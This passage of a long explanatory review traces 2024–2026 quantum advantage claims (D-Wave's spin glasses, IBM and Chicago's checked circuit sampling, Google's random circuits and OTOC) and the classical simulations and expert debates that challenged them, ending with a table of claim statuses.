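Five days later D-Wave (2026) replied in a press release that its result stood. Its chief executive, Alan Baratz, argued that overturning it would require "reproducing the full scope of our demonstration". A 2025 comment by King and colleagues had already listed what the Flatiron group had not reproduced. The group had not attempted the biclique lattice, the largest three-dimensional lattices or the longest anneals. It had computed correlations between two spins but not the Binder cumulant, and had not produced samples of whole spin arrangements. It had used only fractional couplings between −1 and 1, while D-Wave had also used couplings of exactly −1 or 1, which make correlations spread faster.

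The objection about couplings has better support than the one about the Binder cumulant. King and colleagues estimated that the Flatiron method would take hundreds of thousands of processor-years to compute the Binder cumulant at 567 qubits, but they got this figure by scaling up the time for one pair correlation, and they acknowledged that sampling might be faster. For the couplings, Nocera, Raymond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, ran the Flatiron method on couplings of −1 or 1 and on longer anneals, and its errors rose sharply compared with the annealer's.

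They also tested a prediction. Tindall and colleagues had expected their error on cubic lattices to fall at larger sizes, because the shortest loops would disappear. No correct values existed for 128 qubits, so Nocera and colleagues used the annealer as the reference. If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, then

(difference between them)² ≈ (annealer's error)² + (network's error)²

A difference of 10% and an annealer error of 6% would imply a network error of 8%. Between 54 and 128 qubits, the estimated network error stayed level for fractional couplings and rose for the others. This counts against the prediction, but the calculation assumes that the annealer's error doesn't grow with size. The team had evidence for this assumption on square lattices of up to 90 sites, but for cubic lattices of 128 sites it is one of the things a sceptic would want checked.

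D-Wave's press release also described the biclique cases as beyond the reach of current classical methods. Twenty-four days later, Sels, a co-author of the Flatiron paper, released *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (2026). Sels replaced each quantum spin with a classical arrow that starts in a partly random direction and turns in the field of its neighbours, then averaged over many random starts. This method works best when every spin has many neighbours, which is where tensor networks work poorly. Sels reproduced the Binder cumulant's scaling for anneals of up to 40 nanoseconds, with a power of 5.96 against a theoretical 6. However, Sels left out D-Wave's doubling of qubits at each site and compared overall measures of order instead of every pair correlation.

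*Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) filled part of that gap in September. Wiersema also co-authored D-Wave's original paper. At small sizes, an improved version of the EPFL method came close to the annealer's accuracy on all four lattices, but it had trouble with the larger cubic ones. On a 72-spin biclique, it agreed with the annealer to within 7.6%. The simulations took hundreds of GPU-hours, while the annealer took seconds. Wiersema concluded that the simulations "sharpen, rather than settle" the question.

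| Reply | Lattices | Annealing times | Largest case | Growth of cost with N spins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mauron and Carleo | Diamond | 7 ns | 128 spins | N³ |
| Tindall and colleagues | Square, diamond, cubic | Mainly 7 and 20 ns | Hundreds of spins (54 on cubic) | N |
| Sels | Biclique | 4 to 40 ns | 256 spins | N² |
| Wiersema | All four | 7 and 20 ns | 128 spins (diamond), 72 (biclique) | N⁶ |

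None of the four replies covers couplings of exactly −1 or 1, or the largest cubic lattices. Combining the replies is fair, even though they use different methods, because D-Wave's claim was about the limits of classical computing as a whole.

### Checking both readings against the wording

D-Wave set its "full scope" standard before the rebuttals appeared. The 2024 preprint ends by requiring competitors to match the annealer on all the models at small sizes and to reproduce the scaling "up to the largest experimentally achievable sizes". No reply has met that standard, but it gets harder to meet whenever D-Wave builds a better machine. After the Flatiron preprint appeared, King and colleagues extended their cubic lattices from 432 qubits to 3,367.

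D-Wave is also right that it never based its claim on square lattices, which the preprint introduces as problems that classical computers can still simulate. However, the preprint concludes that two-dimensional tensor networks could not reach the annealer's accuracy on an 8-by-8 lattice at 20 nanoseconds, and attributes this to correlations that spanned the whole system. Tindall and colleagues reached that accuracy with a better algorithm of the same general type.

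The claim was weaker in the journal than in the preprint or the press release. In the preprint, King and colleagues wrote that "no known approach" could match the annealer in reasonable time, and that annealers can answer questions "that classical computers cannot". The first statement may well have been true in March 2024, because the loop corrections that the Flatiron group used date from that September. In the *Science* version, *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2025) wrote only that "several leading approximate methods" fall short and that such questions "may remain out of reach". A new method doesn't contradict that. *Beyond Classical*, D-Wave's press release for the same paper, announced the "first and only" demonstration of supremacy on a useful problem, and said that the magnetic materials simulation would take a classical supercomputer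 nearly one million years.

### Instances, families and scaling

Identifying what kind of claim is being rebutted resolves much of the disagreement. A claim about an instance concerns particular inputs, a measured quantity and an accuracy, so one classical run that computes that quantity for those inputs to that accuracy refutes it. The 2023 simulations refuted the popular version of IBM's claim in this way, and Oh and colleagues did the same for claims based on the photon experiments of the time.

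A claim about a family covers all the inputs that some rule generates, such as every diamond lattice with random couplings up to 567 qubits. What a rebuttal must show depends on whether the claimant means "every" or "some". If the claim is that every member is out of reach of classical computers, a single counterexample is enough. If it is that some members are, a rebuttal has to cover the whole family, including the hardest members. The Simons Foundation's headline fits the "every" reading, and D-Wave's defence fits the "some" reading. Classical computers can simulate some of these spin glasses, but no one has yet shown that they can simulate all the cases D-Wave ran.

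A scaling claim is about how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so no single run can refute it. The rebuttal needs a method whose computation grows more slowly and whose accuracy holds up as the problems get bigger. It also has to specify which aspect of the problem is growing. The computation in Tindall and colleagues' method grows linearly with the number of qubits when the annealing time is fixed, but longer anneals need larger links between tensors. Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on others. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) reports that the same technique fails on a different quantum experiment.

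A rebuttal can also refute the computing time claimed for a case it doesn't reproduce. Suppose Wiersema's 72-spin run took 200 GPU-hours. With run time growing as N⁶, where N is the number of spins, a 567-spin run would take about 240,000 times as long, or about 5,400 years on one GPU. Wiersema says the largest cases would require a prohibitive amount of computation, and nobody has shown that the method would stay accurate at that size. But if it did, the run would take far less computation than the claimed million years on the entire Frontier supercomputer.

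## A 2026 claim built to be checkable

Nobody has simulated D-Wave's largest cases, so nobody can compare the annealer's answers for them with correct ones. Random circuit sampling has the same problem because a circuit too hard to simulate is also too hard to score with XEB. IBM calls the usual workaround, inferring the score from easier circuits, a "proxy of a proxy". *A game of quantum advantage* includes a formal version of the problem, in which an efficient way to tell the device's samples from imitations for random circuits would also provide an efficient approximate simulation.

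One way around this is to hide a secret in the circuit that lets its designer check the samples. In the first such scheme, an outsider extracted the secret and forged the samples on a classical computer. According to Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?*, schemes with stronger guarantees need about as many qubits and operations as factoring large numbers, which is far more than current machines can handle.

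In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (July 2026), Martiel, Chung and colleagues at IBM and the University of Chicago started with a circuit that classical computers can simulate and measured how well their chip ran it. They then made the circuit harder to simulate, in a way that should hardly affect the quality of the output.

### Turning an easy circuit into a hard one

The easy circuit consists of Clifford gates, a limited set that can entangle qubits strongly but always produces states with a short description. Experimenters can measure a qubit in three basic ways, called X, Y and Z. In a state prepared by Clifford gates, some joint measurements always give the same result. For example, the X results of qubits 1 and 5 might always agree. Physicists call these joint measurements the stabilizers of the state. Seventy independent stabilizers completely determine a 70-qubit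 state and take about 10,000 bits to write down, while the full list of amplitudes has 2⁷⁰ entries.

Stabilizers can also be used to measure fidelity directly. Each has a value of 1 if the predicted result always occurs and 0 if it occurs half the time. The fidelity of an n-qubit state is the average value over all 2ⁿ stabilizers, including products of the independent ones. A two-qubit state has four, one of which is trivial and always has the value 1. If the others are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the fidelity is (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/4 = 0.85. For 70 qubits, a random sample of stabilizers is enough for a good estimate, and the team measured 80 of them.

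Faults would ruin most runs of such a deep circuit, so the team added 27 check qubits to the 70 data qubits. They chose which data qubits each check qubit interacts with, and when, so that the check qubit reads 0 if nothing goes wrong. They discarded every run in which a check qubit read 1, which left about 6 runs in 10,000. This raised the fidelity 29-fold, to 0.32.

Up to this point the circuit is easy to simulate. The T gates make it hard. Each one multiplies the amplitude for the result 1 by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn. Methods that track stabilizers slow down exponentially as the number of T gates grows. By one conjecture, simulating a circuit with t T gates this way takes at least about 2^(0.228t) terms, or roughly 10³² for the 468 T gates in this circuit.

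T gates can also disturb the checks. A Z fault rotates the same amplitude by half a turn, so a T gate acts like a partial Z fault. It leaves the checks undisturbed only where they would miss a Z fault, so the team put T gates only in those places. IBM's chips implement T gates by changing the phase reference for later operations, which adds no noise, so the checks should catch the same faults with or without T gates.

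The T gates could then reduce fidelity only through faults that leave the final state of the Clifford circuit unchanged but could damage the state once the T gates are present. Using simulated faults, Martiel and colleagues estimated that this could lower the fidelity by at most 0.013. Allowing for statistical error, they certified with 95% confidence a fidelity of at least 0.284 for the hard circuit, compared with about 0.002 for Sycamore.

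The certificate assumes that the device's errors behave like random X, Y and Z faults and that T gates add no errors. The team tested these assumptions where it could. Runs with and without T gates passed the checks equally often. The bound also agreed with direct measurements on circuits with 5 T gates and with XEB scores on circuits with about 75. This is better evidence of quality than earlier sampling experiments had, although it would not convince someone who distrusts the whole description of the hardware.

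### The announcement

When IBM (2026) announced the result on 30 July, Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research and a co-author of the paper, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". The chip had produced 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes. *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reported the claim and two related ones, and its headline included the phrase "dared others to prove them wrong".

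Gambetta described the computation as "beyond the practical reach of classical computers". Martiel and colleagues made a narrower claim in their paper. They estimated that the task was infeasible for current tensor-network and stabilizer-based algorithms, and they expected the time needed to simulate this circuit to change as methods and hardware improved.

The dispute that followed involved four circuits, all on the public Quantum Advantage Tracker. They are easy to confuse, so the table gives each a name.

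| Name | Tracker entry | Data qubits | Source of difficulty | Hardware fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April line | #151, 29 April | 70 in a line | Final measurement in a non-Clifford direction, no T gates | 0.37 (measured) |
| July line | #228 | 70 in a line | 468 T gates | At least 0.284 |
| September ring | #245, 11 September | 64 in a ring | 314 T gates | At least 0.349 |
| November revision | #264, 10 November | 64 | T gates, 35 of them in the first half | At least 0.162 |

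### August: sweeping along the line

The July threshold was the circuit in IBM's announcement. Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, computed the exact probabilities of all 2,051 strings IBM had published. The computation took 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs.

Manabe and colleagues simulated the circuit qubit by qubit, from one end of the line to the other, whereas most simulators follow the state of all the qubits forward in time. They kept a table of every effect that the qubits already processed could have on the next one. The circuit has 70 layers of two-qubit gates, but any two neighbours interact only in every other layer, so 35 gates connect them. Each of these gates is a sum of two simple terms, so the table has 2³⁵ entries, which take up 256 gibibytes and fit on eight GPUs. The 468 T gates, which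 had seemed to require 10³² terms, don't enlarge the table because they act on single qubits.

Martiel and colleagues had also considered tensor networks, but the best order their search program found needed a table of 2⁴³ entries. That is 256 times as large as Manabe and colleagues' table, though the two teams may have counted slightly differently. Manabe and colleagues describe sideways contraction as a standard idea. Like Google's estimate of 10,000 years, Martiel and colleagues' estimate reflected how well one search had done rather than how hard the circuit was to simulate.

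The August computation didn't produce new samples. Manabe and colleagues projected that matching the chip would take 583 of the 2,051 calculations and 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs. That is 28.4% of the calculations, because a simulator that only has to match a fidelity of 0.284 can compute that share of the samples properly and replace the rest with random bits. Even without this projection, the completed run showed that the circuit was within practical reach of classical computers.

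Manabe and colleagues also used the exact probabilities to estimate a fidelity of about 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.40. This is consistent with IBM's certificate and supports the performance claim. Martiel and colleagues later added a section headed "Independent validation of original open-boundary experiment" to their supplement.

In the September version of the experiment, they also joined the two ends of the line into a ring. This defeats the sideways method because dividing a ring takes two cuts. With 73 layers, about 73 gates cross the two cuts together, so the method would need a table of about 2⁷³ entries, more than the full list of 2⁶⁴ amplitudes. Manabe and colleagues judged the new circuit infeasible for their exact tensor-network methods.

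### November: eight GPUs

That assessment did not rule out other methods. A tracker entry dated 22 September, eleven days after the ring appeared, describes a program by K. Renaud that computed exact probabilities for the ring's hardware samples. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) used eight GPUs to generate new samples for both the September ring and the April line (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*).

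The April line had looked particularly hard, and its designers estimated classical running times of up to 10²⁵ seconds, partly because its qubits were so strongly entangled. Qiu and colleagues used that entanglement to simplify the problem. Measuring one qubit of a maximally entangled pair gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the result determines the other qubit's state. The 70 qubits can be split into two halves of 35 that are related in the same way. The program picks 35 random bits for one half, then computes the resulting state of the other half, which has only 2³⁵ amplitudes.

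It produced 1,726 samples in 1,265 seconds, compared with 1,950 on the chip. Apart from rounding, the samples come from the ideal distribution. The memory the method needs still grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Storing the state of one half takes 256 gibibytes for 70 qubits, 8 tebibytes for 80 and 256 tebibytes for 90, so a somewhat larger version of the April experiment would be out of reach.

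The September ring has T gates inside the circuit, so this shortcut fails. Qiu and colleagues built on Renaud's code and replaced each T gate with an extra qubit, which turns the circuit into a Clifford state on 64 + 314 = 378 qubits. They then summed over the extra qubits one at a time. For each sample, the program picks the first 44 bits uniformly at random, computes the amplitudes of all 2²⁰ ways to complete the string, and draws the last 20 bits with the correct probabilities. The sampling would be exact if all 44-bit beginnings were equally likely, and they nearly are.

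Qiu and colleagues measured the remaining error by recomputing 64 of the 1,389 samples, chosen before the run, at higher precision. This certified a fidelity of at least 0.908 for the classical samples. With only 64 audits, even a perfect sampler could not have been certified above 0.911. The hardware's certificate was 0.349. The two certificates rest on different assumptions, but the XEB scores use the same ideal probabilities for both sets of samples, and they are also higher for the classical samples (1.01, compared with 0.39 for the hardware).

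The classical run took 864 seconds and the quantum run 870, which Qiu and colleagues call a tie. At equal fidelity, the classical run would probably have been faster. If Qiu and colleagues had replaced about six in ten of its samples with random bits, as Manabe and colleagues' accounting allows, it would have matched the chip's certified fidelity in five or six minutes.

Qiu and colleagues do not report any help from AI, although three of the four work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They say they combined known tools in a new way.

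### Why the checks made the ring easier

The most useful part of the November paper explains why the September ring was tractable. Each check is a joint measurement at the end of the circuit. As it is traced backwards through the gates, it spreads over more qubits, and after a few layers it acts on any given qubit as X, Y or Z more or less at random. A T gate is allowed only if every check acts on its qubit as Z or not at all. The gate is therefore always allowed if no check acts on the qubit, and allowed about one time in three if all the checks that act on it do so in the same direction, because that direction must be Z. It is never allowed if they act in different directions, which is almost always the case far from the output.

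The T gates therefore end up late in the circuit. In the September ring, 278 of the 314 are in the last ten layers, and only one is in the first 50. A T gate near the end has few later gates through which to affect other qubits, so it adds little to the cost of simulation. Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on the table their method needs, which has 2ʷ entries:

w ≤ a + e + g + 1

Here a is the number of independent T gates before some chosen layer, e is the entanglement (in bits) that the Clifford gates have created by then, and g is the number of later gates that cross the cuts made by the simulation. The later T gates do not appear in the bound because they lengthen the running time in proportion to their number without enlarging the table. For the ring, with the division after layer 52, the bound is 2 + 31 + 22 + 1 = 56, and the best known order achieves 36.

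As a test, Qiu and colleagues moved some of the ring's T gates to random places in the first half, ignoring the checks. With 36 early T gates, the best w they could find rose from 39 to 54, which makes the table about 30,000 times larger. Their program can handle a w of up to about 40.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a circuit with good checks need not be easy to simulate, and they construct examples. The number of checks doesn't determine how many places are open to T gates, and some circuits have many such places without losing any certified fidelity. The depth of the circuit also matters. They generated random 64-qubit circuits with 16 checks and looked at the first half of each. At 32 layers, T gates were allowed everywhere. At 64 layers, only 6% of places remained, but these still allowed nearly the maximum number of independent T gates. At 96 layers, almost every circuit had no places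 left. The conflict between checking and hardness is therefore clearest in circuits that are somewhat deeper than they are wide, like the September ring. A large w doesn't prove that a circuit is hard to simulate, since it limits only this method.

The explanation also doesn't cover the July line. That circuit had 172 allowed places for T gates in its first 59 layers, and the experimenters used nearly all of them. It was easy to simulate because it was an open line, and the August method would have worked just as well wherever the T gates were.

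Within a week of Qiu and colleagues' submission for the September ring, the experimenters posted the November revision, which they said addressed this classical pressure. It has 35 T gates in its first 35 layers, and the best w Qiu and colleagues could find was 61. A table of 2^61 entries, at 8 bytes each, would fill about 18 exabytes. In late November the revision was still beyond their methods. It has 7 check qubits instead of 12, and its certified fidelity is 0.162, less than half the ring's. This fits the idea that making the circuit harder for classical methods weakened the checking, but two circuits are too few to establish a trade-off.

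### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

The tracker is a public website that a group of quantum and classical computing organisations launched in late 2025. Each entry identifies the exact circuit and gives the method, result, running time and hardware. Quantum and classical attempts appear in the same table. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* describes the site as a way to update and correct results without waiting for a new paper.

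The same post describes an earlier reversal. In October 2025 the start-up BlueQubit published a "peaked" circuit, one designed so that a single string comes up unusually often. The designer knows the string in advance, so the answer is easy to check. A quantum computer found the string in about two hours, and BlueQubit extrapolated a classical time of 3.2 million years. By February 2026 new classical methods took between a few seconds and an hour on BlueQubit's circuits. For one related circuit, the Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page lists two results, both submitted by IBM. An IBM chip took 633 seconds of quantum time plus 197 seconds of classical processing, and a classical method took 38 seconds on one GPU.

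The 2026 dispute also moved quickly. The first completed simulation of Google's hardest circuit took two years to appear, but new classical samples from the September ring took less than two months. The tracker doesn't explain all of this difference, because GPUs and tensor-network methods had improved a great deal by 2026, and Google had also published its samples. The tracker's numbered entries were more clearly useful. "Someone has simulated IBM's experiment" could refer to any of three circuits, and citing #245 specifies which one. D-Wave and its critics never had an agreed list like this, and much of their argument was about which cases counted.

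A shared table of results doesn't settle a dispute when nobody knows the right answer. The tracker also covers experiments that estimate an average instead of producing samples. For one 70-qubit circuit, the tracker lists estimates of 0.673 from an IBM chip, 0.614 from a laptop, and 0.874 or 0.952 from a tensor network, depending on whether the network's result was rescaled. The tracker's page for these experiments says that validation requires provable error bars, but none of the four estimates has any.

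## Has quantum advantage been achieved?

Classical programs matched most of the IBM and Chicago circuits within months. But nobody has simulated any of the larger random circuit sampling experiments that followed Sycamore. Experts who know all these results still disagree about whether they show quantum advantage.

Hagar (2026) argues in *The NISQ Trap* that every flagship demonstration but one was overturned within eighteen months of its announcement. Hangleiter argues that experimenters have achieved quantum advantage. Aaronson argues the same in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a July 2026 blog post replying to Hagar. Hangleiter informally polled colleagues, expecting nearly all to agree, but fewer than half did. Many had dismissed Google's claim after the simulations of Sycamore and had not followed the later experiments.

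### The eighteen-month pattern

NISQ (noisy intermediate-scale quantum) is Preskill's 2018 term for machines that are too noisy for long computations and do not yet correct their errors. Hagar argues that such a machine runs a circuit well only if it is short or highly structured, and that classical algorithms exploit the same features. On this view, the rebuttals were more or less inevitable.

The explanation fits several of the cases. Q-CTRL's electrons sat on a one-dimensional chain and IBM's July circuit was an open line of qubits, and in both cases tensor networks took advantage of the geometry. The explanation fits Hagar's opening example less well. In April 2026 four theorists published a classical algorithm for a trapped-ion experiment on fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. The algorithm works when the particles do not interact, but it would need about 10²⁵ samples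 when they do. Hagar acknowledges that the experiment's main claim, to be beyond exact classical simulation, still stands.

Hagar counts a demonstration of quantum advantage as overturned if someone simulates it classically, if it relied on structure that classical methods can exploit, or if a theorem shows that circuits of its kind are easy to simulate. Hagar applies the last criterion to Google's random circuit sampling on its Willow chip, announced in December 2024. Hagar agrees that nobody has reproduced the samples, but thinks a theorem from October 2025 settles the case.

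Hagar also scores the record against five properties of an ideal quantum advantage that Huang, Choi and colleagues proposed in *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025). One is that the answer can be checked efficiently. Random circuit sampling does badly on that test, but a computation can be hard to check and still be beyond the reach of classical computers.

### Hangleiter's argument

Hangleiter has to define the task a machine performs when its fidelity is only 0.1%. The proposed task is to sample from some state whose fidelity with the ideal output state of a typical random circuit is at least a stated value, using whichever combination of X, Y and Z measurements somebody chooses. The machine must fix the state before it receives the choice of measurements. Without this condition, coin flips would meet the definition, because every such circuit has a state with a fidelity of about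 π/4 (0.79) to the ideal one that gives uniformly random bits in the standard measurement. Hangleiter credits AI models that commented on a draft with pointing out this loophole.

The definition requires Hangleiter to assume that the experiments would have done equally well with the other measurements, since most of them measured each circuit in only one way. This is reasonable, because changing the measurement takes only one-qubit gates, which are the most accurate ones, and one recent experiment did choose the measurement after preparing the state. Hangleiter also concedes that the definition came after the fact. In 2019 Google instead described the task as sampling with a high enough XEB.

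The scaling premise concerns what happens as circuits grow. With n qubits, d layers and an error rate of ε per qubit and layer, the fidelity is roughly

F ≈ e^(−εnd)

Measuring a fidelity of F takes about 1/F² samples, so measurement stays practical only if the fidelity doesn't shrink exponentially as qubits are added. With n qubits, this condition is met if the error rate falls in proportion to 1/n and the circuit depth grows no faster than log n. Hangleiter knows of no efficient classical algorithm for the task under these conditions. Low fidelity makes the best classical methods somewhat faster, but they still take exponential time.

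Critics reply that the natural assumption is a constant error rate, for which efficient classical algorithms exist. Hangleiter answers that error rates have fallen as chips have grown, and that error correction can keep lowering them. A more serious objection, in Hangleiter's view, is that the strong theoretical evidence for hardness applies to nearly perfect sampling, with a fidelity of perhaps 90%, and not to sampling with a fidelity of 0.1%. For low fidelities, the main evidence is that people have looked for a fast classical algorithm and not found one.

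The evidence for a practical gap comes from a series of experiments. Google followed its 53-qubit chip of 2019 with circuits of 67 and 70 qubits in 2023. The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) went from 56 qubits to 83. Both groups reduced error rates from about 0.6% to 0.4% for two-qubit gates and from about 4% to 1% for measurements. Quantinuum, whose trapped-ion machines can connect any pair of qubits, used 56 qubits and later 98, with error rates of 0.15% or lower. To Hangleiter's knowledge, only the 2019 experiment has been simulated on classical computers. Simulating USTC's first experiment is probably feasible too, since one group estimated that it would take a few days on thousands of GPUs.

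Quantinuum's results are the strongest of these because their fidelities are around 10%, compared with around 0.1% for the superconducting chips. Lower fidelity makes a device easier to imitate classically, but a fidelity of 10% reduces the classical work only about tenfold.

### A fidelity that nobody measured directly

The last premise is that the machines reached the fidelities their makers report. Low fidelity makes the samples easier to imitate but no easier to score, so the teams had to infer the scores of their hardest circuits. They extrapolated from smaller circuits and from structurally simpler circuits of the same size. Google also averaged the probabilities from modified circuits that were easier to simulate. Quantinuum ran its circuits backwards and counted how often the qubits returned to their starting state.

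Error rates for individual operations provide another check. In Sycamore's hardest circuit, one-qubit gates failed about 0.16% of the time, two-qubit gates 0.6% and measurements 4%. If the errors are independent, the chance of none at all is

0.9984¹¹¹³ × 0.994⁴³⁰ × 0.96⁵³ ≈ 0.0015

which is close to the reported 0.002. Hangleiter's case is that such different routes would agree only by a strange coincidence if the answer were wrong. People have since computed the XEB of the 2019 samples directly, and the result agreed with Google's estimate within the error bars.

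Gil Kalai, still unconvinced, objects in the comments on Aaronson's post that Google hasn't published the error rates of individual gates, so outsiders cannot repeat its calculation. He also argues that multiplying error rates reveals little about correlations between errors, because fidelity measures only the chance that no error occurs. This second objection matters for his doubts about error correction, but much less for whether a machine sampled with the stated fidelity.

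Another problem is that XEB tracks fidelity only when the noise is weak. Above a critical error rate, proportional to 1/n, XEB can stay fairly high while the fidelity falls almost to zero. Sycamore was right at that rate, and Google's later experiment was well below it. Classical programs can exploit this gap between XEB and fidelity. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* reports that one program, which simulates the two halves of Sycamore's circuit separately, reaches 12% of the chip's XEB score in about a second on one GPU. The case for quantum advantage is therefore weaker for someone who accepts only the XEB of the samples as evidence. Hangleiter considers the claim plausible but not settled on that evidence alone.

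Hangleiter compares the evidence for quantum advantage to the Bell tests of the 1980s, which showed that entangled particles are correlated in ways no local mechanism can explain. Most physicists believed those results even though the experiments also had loopholes. The comparison is fair for a scientist who trusts the laboratory, but it would not reassure a customer who suspects the seller of faking the samples.

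### What the 2025 theorem covers

The theorem that Hagar relies on comes from Lee, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Classical simulation of noisy random circuits from exponential decay of correlation*. It applies to random circuits on a grid with a constant error rate. The proof has two main steps:

- Noise gradually erases the effect of the early layers, so a program can drop them and simulate only the last few.
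- The program then divides the grid into patches and samples them one at a time, taking into account only the neighbouring patches.

Both steps require distant patches to be nearly independent once the bits between them are known. Lee and colleagues assume this and support the assumption with simulations of 32-qubit lines and 32-by-32 grids. For one of the two classes of noise they tried on the grid, the correlations were too small to measure reliably.

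Aaronson's post objected that the algorithm takes time exponential in the depth of the circuit. Hagar replied in the comments that this is true only of an intermediate result, and that the main theorem gives a running time that doesn't depend on depth. Hagar was right, and Aaronson accepted the correction. Aaronson then asked whether noise had come anywhere near wiping out the computation in Google's and Quantinuum's circuits, given that both teams still found a signal. Hagar answered that a circuit can give a positive XEB even when its early layers no longer affect the output, and that it was "an open question" whether the algorithm is practical for the existing experiments.

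That answer concedes too much for the word "closed". For a two-dimensional grid, the theorem guarantees a running time of at most about

exp(c × [ln(n/δ)]⁴)

where c is an unknown constant and δ is the permitted distance between the program's distribution and the device's. If errors simply replace correct samples with random bits, a device with a fidelity of 0.001 is so noisy that coin flips are within a distance of about 0.0007 of its output. Reproducing its signal needs a smaller δ, such as 0.0001. With 70 qubits, the fourth power is then about 33,000. Brute force takes about 2⁷⁰ steps, or e⁴⁹, so the guarantee is better than brute force only if c is below about 0.0015. Bounds like this are often loose, and the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem alone doesn't put a 70-qubit experiment within reach.

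Lee and colleagues say that their algorithm fails for circuits in which any qubit can interact with any other, and they cite the trapped-ion experiments as an example. The algorithm therefore doesn't apply to Quantinuum's experiments, which use trapped ions. Hagar's paper omits Quantinuum's random circuit sampling, the best evidence that quantum advantage has been achieved.

Hagar's point about circularity is stronger, since the evidence that the chips kept a signal is extrapolated. But the 2019 result passed a direct check, and Quantinuum measured how well the state survived by running circuits backwards, which doesn't require computing any ideal probabilities. Aaronson and Hagar agree that a lasting advantage, one that keeps growing with the size of the problem, requires error correction.

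### A sampler that ignores the circuit

Also in July 2026, the physicist Sangchul Oh (2026), in *Frozen-Tree Sampling Refutes Quantum Advantage of Random Circuit Sampling*, described a program that produces ten million strings of 1,000 bits in a few seconds. (The photon simulations described earlier were by a different Oh.)

The program builds each string bit by bit. At each step it draws a random probability that the next bit is 0, and it reuses that probability whenever a later string begins with the same bits. For example, if it draws 0.6 for the first bit and 0.3 for the bit after an initial 0, the string 00 has probability 0.18. Oh proves that if the program draws these probabilities from the right distributions, the complete list of string probabilities has the same statistics as the list for a random quantum state.

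However, Oh's program doesn't use the circuit. Hangleiter's task, like Google's, is to sample from a given circuit's distribution. The program samples from a different distribution of the same general type, which is like rolling a different loaded die from the one requested. Its XEB is 1 when calculated with its own probabilities, but averages about 0, the same as coin flips, when calculated with the given circuit's, because the two sets of probabilities are unrelated.

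Oh acknowledges that the two distributions differ and that any surviving advantage must lie in the distribution for the specific circuit. Oh does refute the use of tests that examine only the general statistics of the samples. But the XEB scores in the sampling experiments are calculated for particular circuits, so the word "refutes" in Oh's title is wrong for the task as defined.

### Experiments with checkable answers

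Some newer experiments estimate a number instead of producing samples, so a second quantum computer can check the result. Hagar's one exception is an experiment of this kind, which Google published in October 2025. It measured an out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC), which shows how a small disturbance spreads. The chip runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit in reverse and measures another qubit. Without the disturbance, the forward and reverse runs would cancel and the value would be exactly 1. In the hardest version, the chip does this twice on 65 qubits. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 13,000 times as long to reach similar accuracy.

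The review *Quantum Advantage* lists several classical methods that Google's team tried, including neural networks and various approximations, none of which competed with direct tensor-network calculation. In April 2026 Google researchers added belief propagation, the technique used against IBM's and D-Wave's claims. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* reports that belief propagation with moderate computing resources already failed on two 23-qubit circuits. It also reports that another classical method can handle the simpler, one-disturbance version of the experiment at 40 qubits and probably at 95. The claim of quantum advantage therefore depends on the harder version, and most of the people who have tested it work for Google.

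Hagar accepts that the result still stands but lists several weaknesses. Google could compare the chip with exact answers only up to 40 qubits, and it multiplied the raw signal by about twenty to correct for noise. The scoring also removes the average and spread of the values across circuits. That last choice is defensible, because both are easy to compute classically and including them would have made the classical imitation look better than it was. Hagar's most serious objection is that Google was stricter with one classical method than with its own chip. The method, which leaves out some gates, takes minutes to hours per circuit on the Frontier supercomputer, compared with 2.1 hours on the chip. Google excluded it because nobody can determine its error at 65 qubits, but the chip's accuracy at that size is also a projection.

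Aaronson's other candidate is the two-dimensional Fermi–Hubbard model, which Google and Quantinuum have both simulated. Aaronson writes that in some regimes, the best available estimates of certain quantities "apparently now come from quantum computers". This claim is more tentative than the case for sampling. A commenter also noticed that the post's supporting link leads to a paper on the one-dimensional model, which classical programs handle well, as Q-CTRL found.

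### Counting the claims

The table lists sixteen major claims and leaves out some intermediate versions of the same machines. "Matched" means a classical computer has reproduced the result well enough to defeat the claim or, in Q-CTRL's case, could do so according to a credible estimate.

| Date | Claimant and task | Status, late November 2026 | Time to rebuttal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2019 | Google, 53-qubit sampling | Matched | 24 months |
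| December 2020 | USTC, photons (Jiuzhang) | Matched | 30 months |
| June 2021 | USTC, 56-qubit sampling | Within reach, not simulated | – |
| June 2022 | Xanadu, photons | Matched | 12 months |
| April 2023 | Google, 67- and 70-qubit sampling | Standing | – |
| June 2023 | IBM, 127-qubit spin model | Matched | Under 1 month |
| March 2024 | D-Wave, spin glasses | Partly matched | 12 months |
| December 2024 | Google, sampling on Willow | Standing | – |
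| 2025 | USTC, 83-qubit sampling | Standing | – |
| 2025 | Quantinuum, 56-qubit sampling | Standing | – |
| August 2025 | USTC, photons (Jiuzhang 4.0) | Standing | – |
| October 2025 | Google, OTOC | Standing, disputed | – |
| October 2025 | BlueQubit, peaked circuit | Matched | 4 months |
| 2026 | Quantinuum, 98-qubit sampling | Standing | – |
| May 2026 | Q-CTRL, one-dimensional Fermi–Hubbard model | Matched | 3 months |
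| July 2026 | IBM and Chicago, checked sampling | Matched | Weeks |

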